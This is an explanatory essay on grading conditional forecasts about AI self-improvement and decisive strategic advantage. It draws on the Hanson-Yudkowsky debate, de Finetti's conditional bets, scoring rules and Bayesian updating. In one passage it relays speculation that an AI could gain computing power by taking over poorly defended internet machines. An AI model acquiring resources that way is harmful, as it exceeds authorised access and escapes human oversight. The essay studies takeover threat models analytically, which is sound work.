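# Refuted or untriggered: how to grade conditional forecasts about AI when the condition has not occurred

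## The forecast of a decisive lead and the problem of grading it

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a debate, in blog posts, about how artificial intelligence would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky forecast that an AI able to improve itself would quickly go from modest to vastly superhuman ability and far surpass every rival. Hanson doubted it. Readers usually take this as a conditional forecast, in which the start of self-improvement is the trigger and a runaway lead for one project is the predicted result.

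As of late 2026, nobody has such a lead, and several laboratories are close together at the front of the field. People disagree about whether self-improvement has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term for an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and states, "We are not there yet." OpenAI has used the term in two senses. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026) quotes a company document that reported "early signs" of self-improvement, meaning that AI speeds up AI development. In another policy statement, OpenAI wrote that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today". In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun said that a kind of self-improvement has gone on for years, since programmers use each generation of models to help write the code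 for the next.

The closeness of today's rivals might refute Yudkowsky's forecast, weaken it, or have no bearing on it because the race he described has not started.

### Self-improvement, takeoff and the decisive lead

Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster. Yudkowsky explained it with a bond in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate. An investor who buys a $100 bond at 5 per cent and spends the interest collects $5 a year, or $250 over fifty years. An investor who puts the interest into more bonds has about $1,147 at the end. The first investor's return is y = mt, where t is time and m the rate. Reinvestment gives dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). For AI, y stands for the system's ability. While people do the research, the researchers' intelligence stays about the same from year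 to year. Once AI does the research, each gain in its ability also speeds up the research.

Yudkowsky expected this loop either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his word for explosive growth, rather than to produce a smooth exponential. A simple model shows why there might be only two outcomes. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round k times as large. If k is 0.5, all the rounds together never add up to more than twice the first, but if k is 1.5, the tenth round alone is about 38 times the first. Yudkowsky compared the loop to a pile of uranium, in which the chain of fissions dies out below a critical size and grows above it. He thought a gentle takeoff unlikely because it would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

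One reader objected under the post that the exponential equation contains no boundary between fast and slow. That is correct. If m is 2 per cent a year, ability doubles every 35 years, and if m is 5 per year, it doubles every seven weeks. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this objection in a reply to another reader. He argued that the speeds people would experience as gradual are a narrow band in a very wide range, and that he was forecasting only that AI's speed would fall outside that band. But he declined to calculate a rate, which makes the forecast harder to grade even if the trigger comes, because there is no predicted speed to compare with the measured one.

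Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In the 2008 debate, a fast or "hard" takeoff meant one lasting weeks or less. LessWrong's reference entry *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, so self-improvement alone does not make a takeoff fast. Yudkowsky also thought a sudden jump in capability could happen without self-improvement. An AI might suddenly gain far more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet. He also pointed out that human intelligence was a sharp departure from what came before, even though no human brain was redesigning itself.

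A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one project to dominate all others if it chooses. A company whose product is the best on the market for half a year has a lead, but not a decisive one, because its rivals still have customers and can catch up. A project could also have a decisive advantage and not use it to dominate. Yudkowsky objected during the debate when Hanson seemed to equate a superior position with domination, since a mind more powerful than any other might leave people alone.

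### Who expected what

*Rapid AI Takeover*, a research report on fast-takeoff scenarios, dates the idea to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. Yudkowsky turned this into a forecast about a single project. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thought the process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

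Hanson expected something closer to the rise of farming or industry, in which many people improve many technologies and no single team ends up in charge. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely than it did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the fast-takeoff argument to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought a faster takeoff would make one project more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

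In a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that systems that are mediocre at improving themselves will arrive before systems that excel at it, so the acceleration should build up in plain view. He made a forecast that statisticians could check, which was that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

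### The four links of the forecast

The forecast of a decisive lead joins several claims, and someone can accept one of them and reject the next:

1. AI reaches the point of improving itself.
2. The improvements compound instead of petering out.
3. They stay inside one project.
4. The gap that results is large enough to be decisive.

Yudkowsky placed the start at the point where an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do it. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own source code. He allowed that a cascade of cruder improvements might get it there. The argument over whether self-improvement peters out or explodes is about compounding, as is Christiano's reply about mediocre self-improvers.

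Hanson's opening posts were mostly about whether improvements stay inside one project. He imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He then named Douglas Engelbart as the real person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, which a secretive team would lack.

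Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse makes an engineer a little quicker but doesn't change the engineer's brain. In the same exchange Hanson listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Information leaks, shared standards and reliance on one another's inputs narrow it, while unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the addition and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams. They seem to have broadly agreed about what determines the size of a lead, but disagreed about whether AI would be a special case.

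With probabilities attached, the links multiply:

P(decisive lead | start) = P(compounding | start) × P(one project keeps the gains | start and compounding) × P(gap is decisive | all of these)

A forecaster might give these 70, 50 and 80 per cent (the figures are invented). Her forecast of a decisive lead, given a start, is their product, 28 per cent. If leaks between laboratories persuade her to cut the middle figure to 20 per cent, the product falls to about 11 per cent, even though her opinion about compounding has not changed. The product does not include her forecast of whether or when the start will come.

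### Refuted, untriggered and void

Consider the warning "if the dam breaks, the village floods". While the dam holds, the warning is untriggered, because a break could still come and nobody has learned what it would do. If the dam breaks and the village stays dry, the warning is refuted. If engineers drain the reservoir and dismantle the dam, the warning is void, because it can never be tested. Untriggered and void warnings have the same record, with no break and no flood, but the villagers have a reason to keep the warning in mind only while the dam stands.

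Most serious forecasts carry a probability, so a single event rarely settles them. An engineer who says a village has an 80 per cent chance of flooding if a dam breaks allows for it staying dry one time in five. If several villages stayed dry after similar dams broke, that would count heavily against her forecast. Her forecast can also lose its support while the dam still stands. It assumes that water from the dam would run towards the village, and a survey would refute that premise if it found that the ground slopes the other way.

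Each link of the AI forecast can be graded separately. Suppose self-improvement starts at one laboratory and every round of gains is smaller than the last. This refutes the claim that gains compound, but leaves open whether one project could have kept a runaway process to itself. Suppose instead that gains compound, but departing staff and published papers carry each advance to four rivals within weeks. Then the claim that gains compound has come true and the claim that they stay inside one project has failed. Whether they would have produced a decisive lead if they had stayed there remains untriggered. A forecast can also become void because of its wording alone. For example, a forecast about what follows "if the first self-improving AI comes from a small secret team" becomes void if a large company builds one first.

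Some evidence from 2026 already bears on individual links in the chain. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. That bears on the start of the chain but does not show whether one round of gains feeds the next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and, after a break in the trend in February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Compounding gains would produce this kind of acceleration, but so could a one-off discovery or a jump in spending on computing. Data from one company also cannot show whether its rivals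 are keeping pace.

The same terms apply to the critics' forecasts. Christiano forecast that a four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling. Neither has happened, so his forecast is also unresolved, and a close race between laboratories in 2026 does not confirm it.

### Three answers

One view is that if the trigger has not occurred, the fact that no project has pulled away does not yet count for or against the forecast. In the same way, villagers who have not seen the dam break cannot yet grade the engineer's forecast of what would happen if it did. This view is fair to a forecaster who meant the condition seriously, but it also lets a forecaster avoid being graded by attaching every bold prediction to a condition that never occurs.

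Others would count the unmet condition against the theory behind the forecast. Engineers seldom warn about a dam they think is sound. If their warning rested on a theory that the concrete was rotten and the dam should probably have failed by now, each winter the dam survives makes that theory slightly less credible, even though the claim about what a failure would do to the village remains untested. The same argument applies to AI only if the theory made the present state of affairs improbable, for example by implying that self-improvement would probably have begun by now. If the theory made no prediction about when self-improvement would begin, the wait is not evidence against it.

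The remaining option is to leave the conditional ungraded and grade what else the theory implies about the years before the trigger. If rotten concrete should leak before it gives way, for example, people can inspect the dam for damp today. Both sides of the 2008 debate appear to have made such interim predictions, for instance about how easily one team's advances would reach another. It is hard to tell which predictions follow from the theory, and only those can count for or against it. A prediction that the theory's author merely happened to hold at the same time is evidence about the author's judgement.

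## How a forecast is scored when its condition never occurs

Bettors have long cancelled bets whose condition fails, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built part of his theory of probability on the practice. In *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, Baratgin (2021) translated a typescript of September 1928 in which de Finetti considered a man who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and then does not throw it. The man "could not claim to have won the bet", de Finetti wrote, but he has not lost it either. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti gave the example of two people who bet on the winner of a football match and agree that a draw cancels the bet. They are therefore betting on the statement "if one of the two teams wins, it will be team A".

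### The called-off bet

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance that recursive self-improvement starts by an agreed date, and a 0.8 chance that one project gains a decisive lead if it does. She can express the second number as a called-off bet, with the payoffs described in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023). She pays 80 cents for a ticket. If recursive self-improvement starts by the date and one project gains a decisive lead, she collects a dollar. If it starts by the date but no project gains a decisive lead, she collects nothing. If it doesn't start by the date, she gets her 80 cents back.

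For de Finetti, P(B given A) is the price a forecaster considers fair for such a ticket. Because the ticket is refunded if A (here, self-improvement) doesn't occur, the price doesn't depend on how likely she thinks A is. Two people can both consider 80 cents fair even if one thinks self-improvement is almost certain and the other thinks it very unlikely.

Her price must also fit her other prices. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Suppose she prices a plain bet on the trigger at 50 cents and a plain bet on "trigger and lead" at 30 cents. An opponent buys the second ticket from her for 30 cents, sells her the called-off ticket for 80, and sells her four-fifths of a ticket on the trigger for 40. She is now down 90 cents. If the trigger fails, she gets 80 cents back. If the trigger comes without a lead, her share of the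 trigger ticket pays 80 cents. If both come, she collects $1.80 and owes a dollar. She loses 10 cents in every case. Given her other two prices, she can avoid a sure loss only by pricing "trigger and lead" at 40 cents, which is 0.5 × 0.8. Textbooks often define conditional probability as P(A and B) / P(A), but de Finetti derived that formula from the bet.

At a congress in Paris in 1935, Bruno de Finetti presented the three results of a conditional bet (won, lost or called off) as three truth values. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2019) quote his definition in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*. "If A, then B" is true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and null, or void, if A is false. They also show how to derive P(B given A) from these truth values. The sentence is true or false only when A is true, and the share of those cases in which it is true is P(A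 and B) / P(A).

According to *Probability and the Logic of de Finetti's Trievents* (2009), most philosophers think David Lewis's results show that no "if... then" sentence can have a probability that always equals P(B given A), but logicians restored the equation in 1991 by adding a third truth value. Ordinary speakers also seem to judge conditionals as de Finetti did. Égré and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which participants marked conditional sentences as true, false or neither, and their answers fitted de Finetti's table better than its competitors.

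A conditional bet is void if its condition has not occurred by the deadline, but the claim behind the bet may still be tested later. Suppose a bet is about what would follow if AI self-improvement started, with a deadline at the end of 2030. If self-improvement has not started by then, the bookmaker returns the stakes. The claim is only untriggered, because self-improvement could still start in 2031.

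A void bet does not make the claim a toss-up, either. Égré and colleagues discuss the sentence "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France". When Paul is in Berlin, the sentence has no truth value in de Finetti's table, yet everyone can assert it with complete confidence. Because Paris is in France, the probability that Paul is in France given that he is in Paris is 1, wherever he actually is. A forecast of a decisive lead also needs support from outside the bet, for example from arguments about whether improvements compound and whether they leak to rivals. That support can be strong or weak even if the condition has not occurred.

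### The "if" of the logic textbook

Introductory logic courses teach a different "if", the material conditional. It makes "if A, then B" false only when A is true and B is false, so the statement is true whenever A is false. Égré and colleagues give the example of John, who was not in Paris yesterday. "If John was in Paris yesterday, then he will be in Milan tomorrow" is therefore true, whatever John's plans are. De Finetti saw the same oddity in his coin bet, where the bettor's statement was true as a material conditional but the bettor still had no claim to the money.

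If self-improvement never starts, the material reading counts both "if self-improvement starts, one project will gain a decisive lead" and "if self-improvement starts, no project will gain a decisive lead" as true. On that reading, Yudkowsky and Hanson would both have been right. Someone defending the forecast of a lead can correctly point out that nothing has contradicted it, but the same is true of the opposite forecast.

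The probabilities are just as unhelpful. On the material reading, the forecaster's claim is true if the trigger does not occur (0.5) or if the trigger and the lead both occur (0.4), so its probability is 0.9. The probability of the opposite claim is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Most of her 0.9 is the probability that the trigger does not occur. Any forecast with a very unlikely trigger is therefore almost certain to be true on this reading. If she cut the chance of the trigger to 0.02 and kept everything else, the probability of her claim would rise to 0.996. It would be 0.982 even if she thought a lead after the trigger only 10 per cent likely.

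### The conditional quadratic score

De Finetti came to dislike one thing about bets as a way of finding out what people believe. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain, the opponent chooses which side of the bet to take, so a person naming a price may shade it according to what she thinks the opponent believes. De Finetti therefore proposed a penalty that depends only on the forecast and the events:

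Loss = I(A) × (I(B) − p)²

Here p is the stated probability of B given A, and I is 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. If the trigger and the lead both occur, the forecaster's loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the trigger occurs without the lead, her loss is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. If the trigger does not occur, the first factor is 0 and there is no score, whatever probability she stated.

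On the material reading, she would score very well if the trigger never occurred. Her claim would have had probability 0.9 and turned out true, for a loss of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Under de Finetti's rule, her loss is 0.04, four times as large, when the trigger occurs and the lead follows as she forecast.

The conditional quadratic score is a proper scoring rule. *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) defines this to mean that a forecaster cannot expect a better score by announcing a probability other than the one she believes. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus discusses a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points if she announces 0.8,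 but 0.8 points if she exaggerates and announces 1.

Under the quadratic rule, someone who believes 0.8 and announces x expects a loss, once the trigger has come, of

0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)²

which is smallest at x = 0.8. Before she knows whether the trigger will come, she has to multiply this by its probability, as Schervish and colleagues point out. With a trigger probability of 0.5, her expected loss is 0.08 + 0.5(x − 0.8)². The multiplication halves the whole curve but leaves its lowest point where it was, so honesty is still her best policy even though she may never receive a score.

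The less likely the trigger, the smaller the expected penalty for dishonesty. If a forecaster believes the conditional probability is 0.8 but reports 1, she adds 0.02 to her expected loss when the trigger has an even chance of occurring, but only 0.0004 when its chance is 1 in 100. If the trigger is impossible, every report does equally well. Properness concerns the score a forecaster can expect beforehand, so it provides no way to grade the 0.8 afterwards if the trigger has not occurred.

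### Scoring the trigger and the lead together

A grader who wants a score at the deadline, whether or not the condition has occurred, can ask for the probability of every possible outcome. The forecaster's numbers give 0.5 for no trigger, 0.4 for a trigger followed by a lead, and 0.1 for a trigger without one. The joint logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

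Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, her score splits into one term for her forecast of the trigger and one for her forecast of the lead. If the trigger and the lead both occur, her score is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 = −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916. If the trigger occurs without the lead, it is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −2.303. If the trigger doesn't occur, her score is only the trigger term, ln 0.5 = −0.693.

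| Outcome by the date | De Finetti's table | Result of the 80-cent bet | Conditional quadratic loss | Quadratic loss on the material reading | Joint logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | void | stake returned | none | 0.01 | −0.693 |
| Trigger and lead | true | gains 20 cents | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.916 |
| Trigger, no lead | false | loses 80 cents | 0.64 | 0.81 | −2.303 |

A critic who agrees that the trigger has an even chance but puts the chance of a subsequent lead at 0.1 also scores −0.693 if the trigger doesn't occur, so the score doesn't distinguish the two forecasters despite their sharp disagreement about the lead. A third person who gave the trigger only a 0.1 chance scores ln 0.9 = −0.105 and beats both, whatever that person thought about leads. This advantage is real, but it reflects only a better forecast of timing. A scoring rule cannot determine whether the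 missing trigger also weakens the theory behind the 0.8, because that is a question about evidence.

The choice of the logarithm matters because adding up squared errors over the three outcomes makes the score depend on the forecaster's view of the lead even when the trigger never occurs. In that case, the forecaster's loss is (1 − 0.5)² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. Someone who also gave the trigger 0.5 but gave a lead after it only a 50% chance would lose 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The squared-error rule is still proper, but here it gives the better score to the person with the vaguer view of the lead, although nobody has learned anything about leads. A grader who prefers squared errors can avoid this by scoring the trigger as one question and the lead given the trigger as another.

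### Forecasters whose conditions never arise

Under the conditional quadratic rule, a cancelled forecast adds 0 to the forecaster's total loss, the same as a perfect forecast. This is harmless in Gilio and Sanfilippo's proofs, but it can badly distort a ranking of forecasters.

If a forecaster makes ten conditional forecasts about remote possibilities and none of the conditions occurs, her total loss is 0. Suppose a colleague assigns a probability of 0.8 in each of ten forecasts, all ten conditions occur, and eight of the predicted results follow. He is perfectly calibrated on these forecasts, but his total loss is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, which looks much worse than hers even though none of her forecasts was tested. The fair comparison uses the average loss over forecasts whose conditions occurred. His average is 0.16, and she has none because none of her conditions occurred. A published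 record should give the number of tested forecasts beside the score so that readers can see this difference.

Even if forecasts are recorded honestly, a commentator can build a reputation on dramatic conditional forecasts by choosing conditions so unlikely that the forecasts are never tested. Asking for the probability of each condition makes this harder. If the first forecaster had given each of her ten conditions a 50 per cent chance, her joint logarithmic score would be 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93. If she had given each a 5 per cent chance, her score would be −0.51, but her audience would have known that she did not expect the conditions to occur.

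That remedy needs many conditions, and the start of recursive self-improvement is only one. People can learn something about a forecaster's general judgement from her record on other conditionals, but that record doesn't test her particular claim about AI.

### Decision markets

Forecasters sometimes influence which condition occurs. In 1999 Hanson, the economist from the 2008 debate, proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each action an organisation might take. The organisation looks at the forecasts, chooses an action, and cancels the markets on all the others, so these markets are in effect called-off bets on a large scale.

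Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this arrangement can reward lying. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market forecast. That forecast is currently a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. Experts earn points for improving on the previous forecast. If she reports her beliefs, the company picks wind and the solar market is cancelled, so she scores zero because her only correction was to the solar forecast. If she instead falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, her correction is scored, and she can expect 2/9. Nobody will check her false report about wind, and the company makes what she believes is the worse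 investment.

Chen and colleagues prove that an organisation can restore the incentive for honesty only if it gives every action some chance of being chosen. It can then give extra weight to the score when an unlikely action is chosen. If the company picks wind one time in a hundred, for instance, it multiplies the wind score by a hundred. The drawback is that the organisation must be willing to sometimes do what its own forecasts advise against. That may be tolerable for a small investment, but hardly for starting recursive self-improvement, and a threat to start it at random would keep forecasters honest only if they believed the threat. Chen and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that doesn't require random choice, in which the organisation asks a single expert to recommend an action and ties her reward to what the organisation wants. With this method, the organisation gives up the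 separate forecasts.

### Forecasts that change the world they describe

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) covers forecasts that influence the events they predict. In one of its examples, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to order social distancing, which keeps the number of cases low. If the government acts whenever the forecast is high, and its action always works, no unconditional forecast can be right. But a conditional forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains correct whether or not the government orders distancing.

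This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, which may or may not be true of a forecast about AI. Suppose the forecast is "self-improvement would give one project a decisive lead". If governments respond by forbidding self-improvement, the forecast has prevented its own test, but it could still have been correct. If laboratories instead respond by sharing their advances once self-improvement starts, the forecast has changed the chance that self-improvement would lead to a decisive lead. The forecaster could fix this by adding a condition, "if self-improvement starts and the laboratories do not share", but each added condition makes a test less likely.

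Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general ensure that forecasters do best by being honest here, even when a forecast affects the outcome only by changing whether the condition occurs. A forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there. The drivers then all take Route B, where she predicts well, and nobody finds out that she was wrong about Route A. A conference poster for the same work gives a case in which a forecaster does best by lying about both probabilities. An event has a 0.25 chance if an action is not taken and a 0.8 chance if it is. The action goes ahead only if she puts the first chance at 0.5 or more and the second at 0.775 or less. Telling the truth blocks the action and gives her an expected quadratic loss of 0.1875. If she announces 0.5 and 0.775, the action goes ahead and her expected loss falls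 to about 0.161.

She gains because the second event is easier to predict. The expected quadratic loss for a forecast f, when the true chance is p, is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the loss from her error, and the second is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would expect. By steering the world towards less uncertain events, she can reduce the second term by more than her errors add to the first.

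Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small additional score for accuracy, so that she has no reason to steer towards a bad action merely because its results are predictable. The second is to estimate the unavoidable uncertainty and subtract it, so that only her error counts. Their estimates require at least two observations under each condition that occurs. This is easy to arrange for traffic, but impossible for the first start of recursive self-improvement, which can happen only once.

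### Annulled questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms now use called-off bets routinely. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) introduced a format that joins two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate how likely the child is if the parent comes true and if it does not. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have 5 per cent of the market by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave the fall a 56 per cent chance if Bing reached that share and a 44 per cent chance if it did not. Once the parent question has an answer, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not occur and scores the other like an ordinary question.

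A conditional pair has an advantage over a single called-off bet because one of its two branches is always scored. For example, the parent question might be "recursive self-improvement starts by 2030" and the child "one project has a decisive lead by 2032". If self-improvement does not start by 2030, Metaculus would annul the branch that assumes it does, but would still score forecasts of a lead without it. Those scores would test the view that a single project could pull ahead by ordinary means, but not the forecast of a decisive lead after self-improvement starts.

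Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished annulled questions from ambiguous ones, and it scores neither. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed, and declares a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. A parent question about recursive self-improvement could easily be declared ambiguous, because the leading laboratories use the term in different senses. If the question did not specify which sense it meant, forecasters could go unscored even though the trigger had already occurred in one of those senses.

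## When the absence of the trigger is itself evidence

A conditional forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted if its condition has not occurred, but the delay may still be evidence about the theory behind it. If someone forecasts that self-improving AI would produce a decisive lead because she thinks AI research needs only a few more insights, then self-improvement should perhaps have begun years ago. Its absence by late 2026 gives her a reason to doubt her theory.

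### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells her how much to doubt it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Let F be a theory on which one project would probably gain a decisive lead, let G be a rival theory on which it probably would not, and let N be the observation that the trigger has not occurred by now. Then

P(F | N) / P(G | N) = P(F) / P(G) × P(N | F) / P(N | G)

The left side is the odds of F against G after the wait, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the wait if F is true divided by its probability if G is true.

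A surprising wait may not help decide between F and G, because only the ratio of the probabilities they give it matters. If the wait had a probability of 0.1 under each theory, the ratio is 1, just as it would be if the probability were 0.9 under each. In the first case, the wait could still be strong evidence for a third theory over both. If someone began with equal confidence in F, G and a theory that gave the wait a probability of 0.9, she would finish with 0.82 on that theory and 0.09 on each of F and G.

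### Three sizes of disagreement about timing

Suppose the chance of a decisive lead, once the trigger comes, is 0.8 under theory F and 0.1 under theory G. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. Someone who finds the theories equally credible will forecast a lead, given the trigger, at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. How that forecast changes as time passes without the trigger depends on how much F and G differ on when the trigger will come.

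The two hypotheses may give the same chance of no trigger by now. If that chance was 0.8 under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, so F stays at 0.5 and the forecast stays at 0.45. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes lung cancer has not predicted when he will start smoking, so if he never does, his healthy lungs are not evidence against her claim.

If the disagreement is mild, with the chance of no trigger by now at 0.6 under F and 0.8 under G, the likelihood ratio is 0.75. Even odds become odds of 3 to 4, so the probability of F falls to 3/7, or 0.43. The forecast becomes 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.40. F has lost some support, though a defender of F can fairly call the loss small.

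If the chance of no trigger by now was 0.1 under F and 0.8 under G, the ratio is 0.125. The probability of F falls to 1/9, or 0.11, and the forecast probability of a lead drops to about 0.18. It cannot drop below 0.1 however long the wait lasts, because the chance of a lead under G is 0.1 and the wait gives no reason to lower that estimate.

| Disagreement about timing | Chance of no trigger by now under F | The same under G | Likelihood ratio | F after the wait | Forecast of a lead after the wait | F if the trigger had come by now |
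|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Sharp | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

People who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the theory if they start from different probabilities. Someone who starts with F at one in three, roughly the probability Christiano gave to a fast takeoff, and applies the mild ratio of 0.75 ends at 0.27. Someone who starts at 0.9 drops only to 0.87 with the same ratio, but would drop to 0.53 with the sharp one.

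The trigger's absence so far can also be evidence for F. If the mediocre self-improvers that Christiano expects first count as the trigger, a gradualist should perhaps expect it sooner than a believer in sudden takeoff does. If we swap the numbers in the mild case, so that the chance of no trigger by now was 0.8 under F and 0.6 under G, the probability of F rises to 0.57 and the forecast probability of a lead rises to 0.50.

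All these forecasts assume that, given the wait so far, a later trigger is equally likely under both theories. If it is more likely under one of them, its arrival would be evidence for that theory, and a forecast about what follows the trigger has to take that evidence into account. In the mild case, for example, the wait has lowered the probability of F to 0.43. If a later trigger has a chance of 0.9 under F but only 0.3 under G, then the probability of F given that the trigger comes is about 0.69, and the forecast of a lead given the trigger is 0.58. That is higher than the original 0.45, even though the wait has made F less credible.

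### What vague timing costs

The last column of the table shows what F would have gained if the trigger had come on time. A theory with no distinctive view about timing stays at 0.50 whether the trigger comes or not. In the sharp case F has fallen to 0.11, but it would have risen to 0.82. Nobody can set up a theory so that she should expect the evidence to favour it, because the possible gains and losses balance when weighted by their probabilities. In the sharp case, a person with even odds began with a 0.55 chance of seeing the trigger by now and a 0.45 chance of not seeing it, and 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 is about 0.5.

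People sometimes try to take credit for being right without risking blame for being wrong. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming but adds that nobody can know when. Each time the market falls, he reminds everyone that he warned them. By the essay's standard, he deserves no credit as a forecaster unless he registers his forecasts in advance, words them so that people agree on whether the event happened, attaches probabilities, and makes enough of them to rule out luck.

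The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. Under almost any theory, markets fall eventually, so a fall at some unspecified time has a ratio close to 1. For the same reason, a calm year is no evidence against the pundit. His mistake is to count the falls as evidence while treating the calm years as irrelevant.

A defender of F who refuses to discuss dates is in a better position than the pundit, provided she claims no credit when the trigger comes. What happens after the trigger still tests her theory. If one project then gains a decisive lead, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the probability of F rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If no project does, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, and the probability falls to 0.18. By comparison, a wait that lowers it from 0.50 to 0.43 is weak evidence. Her theory may be respectable, but until the trigger comes, other people can judge it only by her arguments.

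### Repeated postponement

Forecasters more often name a date, watch it pass, and name a later one. Suppose a believer in F initially thought the trigger was equally likely to come in each of the next five decades. Under her theory, the chance of two decades passing without it was 0.6. This is the mild case again. If the chance was 0.8 under G, the probability of F falls from 0.5 to 0.43.

She can hide the loss from herself by saying that her theory now puts the trigger in the third decade, and then judging this version as if it were new. But that version began with only a fifth of F's probability. The two versions that failed held another two-fifths, and she can't transfer that share to the remaining versions without a reason. After each postponement, an honest believer should name a later date and also become somewhat less confident in F.

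A forecaster can keep postponing the date when she expects the trigger without contradicting herself. If she believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of coming in any given year, however many years have passed, she would expect to wait about ten years in 2010 and about ten more in 2020. The expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay stays constant in the same way. But each year without the trigger is still evidence against her theory if a rival theory gives the trigger a lower yearly chance. Suppose the yearly chance is 10 per cent under her theory, F, and 2 per cent under a rival, G, and the two start out equally probable. Ten years without a trigger are 0.9¹⁰/0.98¹⁰, or about 0.43, times as likely under F as under G, so the probability of F falls from 0.5 to 0.30. After twenty years it is 0.15.

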